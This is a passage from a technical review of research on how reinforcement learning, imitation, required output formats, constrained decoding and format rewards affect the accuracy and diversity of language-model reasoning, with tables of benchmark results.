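| None | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| Imitation | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

The number of incorrect groups fell partly because a more accurate model has fewer wrong responses to sort. The number of correct groups also fell on AIME 2025, where the model had about half as many distinct correct solutions after imitation and then reinforcement learning as after imitation alone. A model can therefore become more accurate while its correct answers become more alike. On AIME 2024, however, the number of correct groups hardly changed.

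Imitation increased the variety of correct solutions in every column. According to the paper, it also preserves incorrect solutions, which matches the results on AIME 2024 but not those on programming. On HumanEval, imitation reduced the 7B model's groups of incorrect solutions from 54.4 to 8.4.

The researchers also grouped sentences by meaning and counted how often each kind occurred. When ranked from most to least common, the frequencies fell roughly exponentially. Reinforcement learning made them fall about 2.5 times as fast, and imitation about a third as fast. After reinforcement learning, a few kinds of sentence make up most of the reasoning and connect to most of the other kinds, whereas after imitation the reasoning is spread across many kinds.

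All of these comparisons use models that different groups had already released. The models with both kinds of training started from the imitation models in the table, but their developers chose their own problems, training lengths and settings, so how much of the narrowing comes from the reward itself cannot be determined from these data. Still, the narrowing appears in both mathematics and programming, and it is what one would expect if training repeatedly favours the responses that already succeed most often.

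### New procedures, or a choice among old ones?

In the parity mixture, reinforcement learning clearly selects among traces the model can already write. The long trace was in the training data, and the reward only made it more common. Matsutani and colleagues describe a body of work that takes the same view of real models. Its main evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Models trained with rewards score higher than the original model when $k$ is 1, but the original model overtakes them when $k$ is large enough.

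For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one response per problem, average success has risen from 5% to 45%. With 100 responses per problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, argue that the reward can nevertheless lead to new combinations. They divide a trace into skills, such as adding or substituting, and routing, which determines which earlier result each skill uses. Worked examples always show the two together. For example, a model may learn that substitution follows the isolation of $x$ without learning that it can substitute any earlier result. During reinforcement learning, the model tries variations, and the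 reward shows which parts matter. As in Barzilai and colleagues' analysis, a step becomes more common if taking it raises the chance of success. The increase is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the model's current probability of taking the step. If the model never takes the step, $q=0$ and the increase is zero, however useful the step would be.

But $q$ refers to a single step, and a procedure is a series of steps. If a problem needs ten choices and the model makes each one correctly 30% of the time, it will produce the whole solution about once in 170,000 attempts. Training on other problems that use the same steps might raise each probability to 90%, and the model would then produce the whole solution 35% of the time, even if it had never been shown that solution. Whether this counts as a new procedure is partly a matter of definition, but the original model produced the solution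 too rarely to use it in practice.

A result from Tsilivis and colleagues supports this. They trained parity models on long traces in which every running product had a 10% chance of being wrong, with each error carried forward. With 50 bits, only about one such trace in 200 would contain no errors, and the final answers would be right about half the time, as with guessing. Imitation seemed to teach the model nothing about the answers. Yet some combinations of reinforcement learning method and sampling temperature still produced an accurate model with a reliable procedure, though almost none of its demonstrations had followed that procedure from beginning to end. At each step, the correct product was still nine times as likely as the wrong one, and reinforcement learning could build on that.

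Chu and colleagues' maze experiments provide similar evidence. The demonstrations took longer paths than necessary, but the larger model found shortest paths more often after reinforcement learning than after further imitation of shortest paths. It used familiar moves but chose its paths differently from the demonstrations.

Kong and colleagues tested the idea on artificial string-editing tasks with known skills and routing. Reinforcement learning on compound tasks taught the individual skills as effectively as training on them directly, and the models could also solve combinations they had not seen in training. This is consistent with the narrowing that Matsutani and colleagues found, because a model can use fewer methods on any one problem and still apply them to a wider range of problems.

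None of these experiments shows a model learning a new kind of step. The multiplication models that had not learned the long form gained nothing from rewards, and in Hanna and Corrado's grid experiment, agents without pretraining never learned the task. The evidence therefore favours the view that reinforcement learning selects among steps the model already takes, though not necessarily among whole traces it already produces.

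This suggests that demonstrations should cover all the steps a model will need, while reinforcement learning can teach the model to combine them. Kong and colleagues got their best results on new combinations when imitation covered every skill and reinforcement learning concentrated on combinations missing from the demonstrations. However, when they withheld a skill from reinforcement learning, practising it in isolation did not repair the gap. Only compound tasks that used the skill did.

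## Does a required output format make models reason worse?

Even if a model has been trained to write out its steps, the person or program using it may not leave room for them. Software that calls a language model usually needs the response in a fixed format, most commonly JSON, which puts named fields between curly brackets so that other software can read them. Developers can use format rewards to train a model to follow a format, but a required format can also affect a finished model, whose weights no longer change.

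Take the four-bit parity question again, with the input −1, 1, −1, −1. Two JSON layouts can hold the same content:

```
{"answer": -1, "steps": [-1, -1, 1, -1]}
{"steps": [-1, -1, 1, -1], "answer": -1}
```

Most language models write from left to right. In the first layout, the model has to give the answer before it has written any running product, so any reasoning behind the answer is implicit, and the steps that follow can only justify it. In the second layout, the steps come before the answer and are an ordinary reasoning trace written in JSON. A third option is delayed formatting, where the model reasons in free text and then puts its answer into JSON.

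Requiring the answer first hurts accuracy mainly when it makes a model commit to an answer before reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to put the answer before the explanation. Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 67% of its accuracy in relative terms and got only about 23% of GSM8K problems right, while LLaDA, a diffusion language model, lost at most 14%. LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and fills in the ones it is most confident about first, so it can write the explanation before filling in an answer that appears above it. It filled in the answer after about 10 of 256 steps on simple sums and at about step 203 on nested calculations, although it got only one of the nested calculations right.

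*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a required format can make models reason worse. If the format allows only a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. These probably don't include determining whether one point in a directed graph can be reached from another. Allowing free text before the answer removes this limit, as in the earlier results on depth. The limit concerns long inputs and does not predict how much worse a particular model will perform.

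### Three ways to impose a format

The simplest way is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may ignore.

Constrained decoding enforces the format. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, and blocks the rest:

$$p_C(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t\text{ allowed}]}{Z_t},$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. If the format requires a number right after `"answer":`, a model that would rather begin with "First, multiply" cannot do so. The rules for what is allowed are called a grammar or, for JSON fields, a schema. Some providers also offer a looser "JSON mode", which aims for valid JSON without prescribing the fields.

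The third way is a forced function call. The developer describes a function, for example one that creates a calendar entry, and the model has to respond by supplying the function's arguments. The model has nowhere to write its reasoning steps unless the provider allows text before the call or one of the arguments is meant for reasoning.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the concern that a required output format might harm reasoning. The table shows the paper's GSM8K results when only an instruction imposed the format.

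| Model | Free text | JSON with any fields | JSON with prescribed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of these losses come from parsing errors rather than worse reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses to these problems could not be parsed, which probably explains most of its drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no parsing errors, so its drop needs another explanation.

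JSON mode did especially badly on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response. On classification tasks, where a model picks one label from a list, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

They concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, but one of their later tests doesn't fit. With GPT-4o mini, decoding that enforced a full schema did better than JSON mode on all three reasoning tasks, even though it was stricter. On Last Letter it scored 86%, compared with 76% for JSON mode and 83% for free text.

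Kurt's rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, comes from .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding tools and so has an interest in the outcome. Kurt points out that the free-text and JSON-mode prompts differed. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming the fields. When Kurt gave Llama 3 8B a prompt that showed the layout, it scored 77% on Last Letter with constrained decoding and 73% without it. That difference is only about six answers out of 150, but the 77% score is good evidence that the very low scores in the original study came from the prompt.

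### How much comes from the instruction?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two causes by running the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. They tested ten models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing (WritingBench). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They accepted a correct answer even if its format was wrong, so the scores reflect reasoning more than compliance with the format.

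The table shows average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks, and the change in percentage points when the model had to use a format.

| Model | Free text | Instruction only | Instruction and constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
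| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open models (the first six rows), a prompt with the format's rules and examples lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. About 70% of the loss therefore came from the prompt. Adding examples or an explicit description of the format did not remove the loss.

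The order of the fields can't explain this loss, because the formats put a reasoning field before the answer. In 71% of the comparisons, the formatted response was shorter than the free one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. This suggests that models treat a field called "reasoning" as something to fill in briefly. Correct answers most often became wrong where the length had changed most, in either direction. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and with one randomly sampled response per question, some answers would have changed anyway.

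The three newer closed models lost no accuracy when an instruction alone imposed the format. They improved on ZebraLogic, where the layout may have encouraged them to work through the clues in order. These results show that a required format doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the robustness comes from training on structured output, from other training or from scale, because the companies don't publish enough about their models.

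Constrained decoding did GPT-5.4 nano no harm on average in JSON, but in XML the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 89% to about 30%. Its responses shrank to between 50 and 90 tokens, and some answer fields contained a promise to solve the problem instead of a solution. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for constrained JSON only. The older GPT-5 nano scored 87% with the same XML prompt and decoder.

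### Larger schemas and forced function calls

Real schemas often have many more than two fields. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested schemas of different sizes on the hardest level of MATH problems, imposing them through instructions alone. Under the longest schema, which takes 1,774 characters to describe, the model must restate the problem, classify it, list pitfalls, check every step and suggest an alternative method before giving the answer.

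| Model | Free text | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer | List of steps, then answer | Longest schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 92% | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 90% | 90% | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 17% | 59% | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 54% | 58% | 47% | 36% |

These are older models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and both Claude models have since been overtaken by stronger ones.

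The effect of losing the reasoning trace is clearest in GPT-4o, which scored 17% with only an answer field and recovered to 59% with a reasoning field before it. Oddly, the other three models did almost as well as in free text, or better, when told to write only the answer. GPT-4o mini's score is especially suspect, because it got only 10% right when a forced function call prevented it from writing steps. In the answer-only test, it probably ignored the instruction and worked through the problem before giving its JSON, which Fan's scoring would have accepted.

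The comparison with forced function calls comes from a separate run with GPT-4o mini.

| Required output | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Longest schema, by instruction | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The drop from 60% to 10% is the largest in the study. When forced to call the function, the model wrote only the function's arguments, with no reasoning before them. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o usually wrote its reasoning before making the call and also scored 57%, about the same as in free text.

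The longest schema left plenty of room for steps, so its losses had other causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 hit the 2,048-token limit on 49% of its responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84%, compared with 89% for free text, so most of its loss came from truncated responses. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly helped. Asking for the same analysis without JSON lowered the model's accuracy from 62% to 54%, while asking for it in JSON lowered it to 34%. The extra analysis therefore accounts for some of the loss, and the JSON format accounts for more.

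Fan's explanation is that formatting and reasoning share a model's limited capacity. Models that do better on other hard benchmarks tend to lose less accuracy. But Sonnet and Haiku were about equally accurate in free text, so the explanation works only if they differ in spare capacity that accuracy doesn't measure. The result for Sonnet is also shaky. When Fan repeated the test with the longest schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, which Fan attributes to a change in Anthropic's service.

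In Lee and colleagues' study, JSON did not hurt Claude Haiku 4.5's performance. This is compatible with Fan's result, because Lee and colleagues used short schemas and a limit of 8,192 tokens, and Haiku also did well with a short schema in Fan's tests. The robustness of newer closed models may therefore not extend to long schemas or tight token limits.

Requiring JSON may make even strong models less accurate on the hardest problems. On 133 AIME competition problems, it lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. With extended thinking turned on, the gap shrank to 2.3 points.

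### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If models reason worse because they are reasoning inside a format, finishing the reasoning first should help. Lee and colleagues tried this by having each open model answer in free text and then, in a second call, convert its response to the required format. Accuracy was within about a point of free-text accuracy or above it, except for Nemotron on the science questions. The second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in 2.

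Some scores were well above those for free text, by 8 points in one case. A call that only reformats a response shouldn't improve the reasoning, so part of this gain may come from answers that the scoring program missed in the free text.

Thinking mode also kept the loss on reasoning tasks small. The model first wrote a trace in its thinking section, and the format applied only to what came after. Compared with free text in thinking mode, no open model lost more than about 3 points on any of the three reasoning tasks. The format hardly affected the traces, since less than 3% of their sentences mentioned formatting. The loss on writing tasks was harder to reduce. LaTeX lowered writing scores by 5 to 16 points, even when the judge saw only the prose without the markup. A second call reduced the loss to 7 points at most, but thinking did not reliably reduce it.

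Fan's version used a single prompt that asked the model to solve the problem in ordinary language first and then fill in JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54% with the longest schema to 82%, and GPT-4o mini's from 37% to 57%, recovering 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. However, the JSON had only three main fields, so the test changed the size of the schema as well as when the model had to write JSON. With a similarly small schema and no separate reasoning phase, Haiku scored 86% and GPT-4o mini scored 47%, so the smaller schema could explain all of Haiku's recovery and about half of GPT-4o mini's.

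CRANE, a method from Banerjee and colleagues, leaves decoding unconstrained while the model reasons and applies the grammar when the model starts a formal expression. It does this without a second call or a separate phase. On symbolic mathematics and logic problems, it was up to 10 points more accurate than either fully constrained or fully unconstrained decoding.

### Can blocking tokens improve an answer?

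Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the decoder has been wrongly blamed. Their proof holds the prompt $x$ and the reasoning trace $R$ fixed and considers only the tokens of the final answer. If the format allows the correct answer $Y^*$, then

$$P_C(Y^*\mid x,R)=\frac{P(Y^*\mid x,R)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;P(Y^*\mid x,R),$$

because each $Z_t$ along the way to the correct answer is at most 1. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, valid wrong answers 0.2 and invalid outputs 0.2. Blocking the invalid outputs raises the correct answer to $0.6/0.8=0.75$. It also raises the wrong ones to 0.25.

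The proof is sound, but it covers only the case in which the reasoning is already finished. A schema with only an answer field prevents the model from writing a reasoning trace, and the formula has no term for that effect. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that constraints on the reasoning can help or hurt, depending on which traces they exclude.

Their experiments used eleven open models, ten to solve the tasks and one to reformat answers. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for four of them, and each pair of columns uses the same prompt. The constraints also required the answer to be a whole number.

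| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, unconstrained | Constrained | Free reasoning, then JSON, unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6% | 63.4% | 68.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.9% |

The constrained decoder did not improve Gemma's arithmetic. Without it, only 0.2% of Gemma's JSON responses matched the required format exactly, and the scoring counted all others as wrong. Typical failures in these tests included a valid JSON object inside a Markdown code block, which many programs would accept.

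Other gains came from giving the model information about the answer that the format alone does not contain. On the Last Letter task, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the decoder to answers of exactly four letters. One model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the constraint made it write "oyaa". For Llama 3 8B with free reasoning, enforcing JSON alone left accuracy at 53.6%, and adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%.

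Reasoning inside JSON was still often worse than reasoning freely, even when both were constrained. On Last Letter, Qwen3-1.7B scored 10% when reasoning inside JSON and 65% when reasoning freely, and its JSON responses were less than half as long. Qwen3-8B, however, did slightly better inside JSON. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the gap is real and, like Lee and colleagues, attribute it to the prompt and layout.

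### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement disappears once one asks what each comparison changed.

| What changed | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Room for steps | GPT-4o with a reasoning field and without one (Fan) | 59% and 17% |
| Layout | Six open models, free text and an instruction to use a format (Lee and colleagues) | 3.9 points lower with the format |
| Allowed tokens | The same models and instruction, without and with constrained decoding (Lee and colleagues) | 1.6 points lower with constraints |

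Lee and colleagues found a small loss from constrained decoding and Nguyen and colleagues found gains, but they scored invalid responses differently. In Lee and colleagues' tests, constrained decoding raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If responses had to be both valid and correct to count, and validity and correctness were independent, the score would have risen from about 32% to 51%. A developer whose software rejects invalid responses would therefore see a large benefit in the same data, while someone measuring only reasoning would see a small loss.

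The small drop in scores may come from grammars that block useful steps. Lee and colleagues' XML grammar for mathematics does not allow the signs < and > inside the reasoning, so a model cannot write an inequality in the usual way. For five of the six open models, constrained decoding in XML lowered mathematics scores by a further 4 to 8 points. In LaTeX, which is made for mathematical notation, the further drop was smaller for all five. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and JSON also caused large further drops for some models. A case like this, where the prompt invites ordinary mathematical reasoning but the grammar forbids part of it, would fall outside the conditions of Nguyen and colleagues' proof.

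The hardest result to reconcile comes from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a study of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn requests such as "Schedule a 30 minute meeting with Leo" into JSON for a calendar. It was correct 91.5% of the time with an instruction alone, but 48.0% of the time with constrained decoding. All the outputs were valid in both cases, and nearly all the constrained failures had only the duration wrong, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

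The model was already writing valid JSON, so blocking invalid tokens should have changed very little, and something else probably differed. The prompt that Ray prints does not list the required fields, so the decoder may have forced a layout that the model would probably not have produced by itself. Some decoders also require the fields in a fixed order, although JSON is valid with them in any order. The duration comes first in the request, but the schema puts it after the title, date and start time. Listing the fields in the prompt, in the order the decoder requires, would test both explanations.

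## What do format rewards and thinking templates do during reinforcement learning?

A required format can change a finished model's answers without changing its weights. During reinforcement learning, the format also affects which responses training makes more likely, so its effects persist in the model. Trainers set the format through format rewards and templates. A format reward gives points for a required layout, regardless of content. A template is the fixed text around the question, and it can prompt the model to fill in a thinking section or close that section before the model starts responding.

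DeepSeek-AI used a thinking template and a format reward for R1-Zero in January 2025. The template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning inside the think tags. These tags let a program find and grade the answer, show or hide the reasoning, and measure its length. But the format reward gives full marks for any text between the tags, so it controls where the reasoning goes but not its quality.

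Under GRPO, a format reward affects training only while responses to the same question differ in format. Once they all comply, each gets the same bonus, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The format reward therefore has the most influence early in training, when a base model (one that has only been pretrained) is still learning which kinds of response work.

### When a penalty outweighs a correct answer

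Format and correctness rewards can be combined in more than one way. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave one point for following the format and another for a correct answer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a harsher rule that gives −1 to any response outside the format. The table shows the reward for each kind of response if the grader can read an answer wherever it appears.

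| Response | Answer only | Format point added | −1 for wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in format | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, not in format | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, in format | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, not in format | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The harsher rule gives a correct answer in the wrong format a lower reward than a wrong answer in the right format. Suppose a weak base model gives eight responses to a question. Two are correct but out of format, four are wrong but in format, and two are wrong and out of format. If only the answer counts, GRPO gives the two correct responses an advantage of about 1.73 and the others −0.58. With the format penalty, the correct responses get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones in the right format get +1, so training pushes the model away from its only two correct responses.

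Zeng and colleagues give this explanation for their results with Llama 3.1 8B. They required a LaTeX box around the final answer, which the base model often left out. When they penalized missing boxes, the model's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could already follow the format and started well, but later its accuracy fell and its traces became much shorter.

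The Qwen result needs a further explanation, because a model that nearly always uses the box has few correct responses penalized for lacking it. One possibility is that the penalty still affects training on problems the model already solves. If all eight responses are correct and one lacks the box, a reward for answers alone gives no signal, but the penalty gives that one response an advantage of about −2.65. Long responses may be more likely to omit the box or hit the length limit before reaching it, so a model could learn to avoid the penalty by writing less. Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

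They trained their ten main models, which have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using only a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved for all ten, and responses became longer for nine.

### The safest way to earn the points

Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, studied a more extensive format, in which tags determine what an agent searches for, remembers and submits. The agent answers several questions by searching an encyclopedia. After each search, it rewrites a block of notes, and the software deletes everything older. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, again a base model, on pairs of questions. In one version, a turn with incorrect tags ended immediately and the agent lost a point.

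The agent learned faster with this penalty but ended up with a lower score, 0.466 instead of 0.709. The score is the number of correct answers per pair of questions, so the agent got about 23% of the questions right instead of 35%. With the penalty, its context also peaked at an average of 515 tokens instead of 640. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the agent mastered the syntax early and then explored too little to learn to keep useful notes.

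Even without the penalty, the grader gave zero if the tags did not match or the number of answers was wrong. The experiment therefore compares two ways of enforcing a format, and the milder one did better.

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe in *FrameThinker* how a format reward can discourage the behaviour that the format is for. Their model answers questions about long videos. It sees a few frames and can then answer or request more frames from a chosen part of the video. Each request must follow a fixed syntax. When the format reward was about as large as the reward for a correct answer, the model soon stopped requesting frames, because guessing immediately safely earned the format reward, while each request risked an error and a total reward of zero.

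Some invented numbers show how much the size of the reward matters. Let $f$ be the format reward and let a correct answer earn 1. An immediate guess is always in format and is right with probability $a$. An attempt that looks at more frames contains a syntax error with probability $e$ and is otherwise right with probability $b$. Looking earns more on average only if

$$(1-e)(f+b)>f+a,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f<\frac{(1-e)b-a}{e}.$$

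With $a=0.3$, $b=0.5$ and $e=0.3$, the limit is about 0.17. With a format reward of $f=1$, guessing earns more than looking (1.3 versus 1.05). Without a format reward, looking earns more (0.35 versus 0.30).

He and colleagues dropped the format reward. An invalid request already ended the attempt, so the model could not earn the reward for a correct answer. They then tried a bonus for making requests, which caused similar trouble. When the model got the bonus regardless of the answer, it repeated the same request in a loop and its reasoning turned into meaningless text. Giving the bonus only for correct answers stopped the collapse. The model still made some requests that contradicted its reasoning, so the researchers added a program that gave such attempts zero reward.

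### Can the task reward enforce the format?

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a model that reasons in rounds. The model writes part of a trace, summarises it, and starts the next round with only the question and the summary. It first learned this layout by imitation. During reinforcement learning, an attempt ended as soon as its format was invalid, and the reward depended on whether the final output was correct. One version multiplied this reward by a factor that favoured fewer rounds. A wrong answer still earned zero, so using fewer rounds increased the reward only when the answer was correct.

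Rewarded only for correct answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 29.5% to 50.9% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Before reinforcement learning, replacing the model's summaries with another model's raised accuracy to 32.4%. Afterward, the same replacement lowered accuracy to 48.4%. Imitation had taught the model to put a summary in the right place, and the task reward then taught it to write summaries that it could use. Yan and colleagues' main experiments do not include a run with an added format reward, so they show that a model can do without one but not that adding one would have done harm.

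Even without a format reward, the agent has an incentive to play safe, because a format error forfeits the whole task reward. In the inequality above, if 45% of attempts contain an error, looking earns 0.275, which is less than guessing earns. Zhou and colleagues saw something like this in the run without the penalty. Around step 150, the agent began to search less while its reward kept rising, apparently because fewer searches meant fewer format errors. It began to search more again only after step 200. An explicit penalty would make it harder for the agent to leave this phase.

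Imitation before reinforcement learning helps by making errors rarer, but it can also lower final accuracy. Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral Small 24B on about 15,000 short mathematics solutions. The fine-tuned model began reinforcement learning more accurate than the base model but finished less accurate, with shorter responses, and 500 steps of imitation did more harm than 100. Yan and colleagues used long traces for their imitation stage, which may be why it did not hurt their models' performance.

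### A loose format and a strict one

Tang and colleagues appear to have reached the opposite conclusion about strictness. They kept their format reward throughout the training of Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a trillion-parameter model that started reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. They compared two formats on a 104-billion-parameter version. The loose format required a thinking section and accepted anything after it. The strict format required a thinking section, then an answer section, then the token that ends the response.

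With the loose format, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The model was adding garbled text after its answer instead of stopping. The strict format prevented this by giving credit only to responses that stopped properly.

The loose format gave the model no incentive to stop. Tang and colleagues' loss may have added to the problem, since at that stage it summed over all tokens without dividing by response length. They chose this loss to encourage longer reasoning, but it gives more total weight to long successful responses, including any useless text at the end. With a different loss, the loose format might have done less harm.

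The strict format also requires simpler behavior than the formats that caused problems elsewhere. A model can learn to close two sections and stop without giving up any way of solving the problem.

| Starting model | What the format controlled | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B (Zeng and colleagues) | A box around the answer | −1 penalty or none | Worse with the penalty |
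| Qwen2.5-7B (Zhou and colleagues) | Searches, notes and answers | −1 penalty or none | 0.466 with it, 0.709 without |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after imitation (He and colleagues) | Reasoning, requests and answers | Large reward or none | Requests soon became rare with the reward |
| A base model with 104 billion parameters (Tang and colleagues) | Thinking, answer and ending | Loose or strict format | Only the strict format stopped runaway length |

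These results do not really conflict, because Tang and colleagues show only that a badly specified format is worse than a well-specified one. They did not compare their strict format with having no format reward. The other three studies show that a model can reason or explore less when trainers add a reward or penalty for format.

The effect of a format reward probably also depends on the starting model. If a model rarely produces the required layout, many of its correct solutions will be out of format, and a penalty will suppress them. A large model does not always produce structured reasoning on its own. Tang and colleagues also needed a hand-designed reward to get structured, self-checking traces from the 104-billion-parameter model, although the trillion-parameter model began numbering its steps and checking its work without one. The evidence favours a small format reward, or none, for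 a model that is still learning a complicated layout, together with a precise rule for where the response ends.

### How much of a gain is formatting?

A model can also score better after training because its answers are now in a format the grader can read. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, which tests a training method that needs no correct answers. The method rewards a model for confidence, measured by how concentrated its next-token probabilities are. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward for format alone, and one of the models with random rewards of 0 or 1. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

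| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Confidence | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

On AIME, the format reward alone raised the score by 4.6 points, 29% of the gain from the confidence reward. On the science questions in GPQA, the format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 22.5% to 34.0%, about two thirds of the gain from the confidence reward, which raised it to 40.0%. GPQA questions have four options, so the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because many answers had not counted at all.

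These shares are rough upper limits on what learning the format contributed, because the random reward had almost exactly the same effect as the format reward despite containing no information about format. Both runs may have improved for a shared reason, such as training strengthening the responses that the model already favoured. Except on GSM8K, the researchers also trained and tested on the same questions, though without showing the model the answers. Anyone who reports a gain from reinforcement learning can compare it with the gains from format and random rewards, and only the gain beyond both is good evidence of better reasoning.

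### Training with the thinking section closed

Templates can also be designed to prevent written thinking. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 have a think mode, in which the model fills a thinking section before it answers, and a no-think mode, in which the template supplies an empty, closed thinking section. The two modes use the same weights and differ only by a few tokens in the prompt. Researchers commonly apply reinforcement learning in no-think mode and report the improvement in accuracy.

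Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, argue that when a model is trained in no-think mode, much of its improvement comes from thinking mode, an effect they call thinking leakage. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics problems with GRPO, always in no-think mode, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with up to 32,768 tokens allowed per response, accuracy improved at all three sizes, rising from 17% to 43% for the 8B model.

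| No-think mode, before and after training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 84% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 94% |
| Activation shift towards think mode | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.56 |
| Accuracy of the original model in think mode | 43% | 69% | 74% |

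Reflection words are expressions such as "wait" and "let me check". The think win rate uses the original model, $\pi_0$, as a judge. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, it compares the probability of the whole text after the think-mode prompt $p_T$ with its probability after the no-think prompt $p_N$, and averages over the tokens:

$$\mathrm{score}(y)=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid p_T)}{\pi_0(y\mid p_N)}.$$

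The win rate is the chance that a response from the trained model scores higher than one of the original model's no-think responses.

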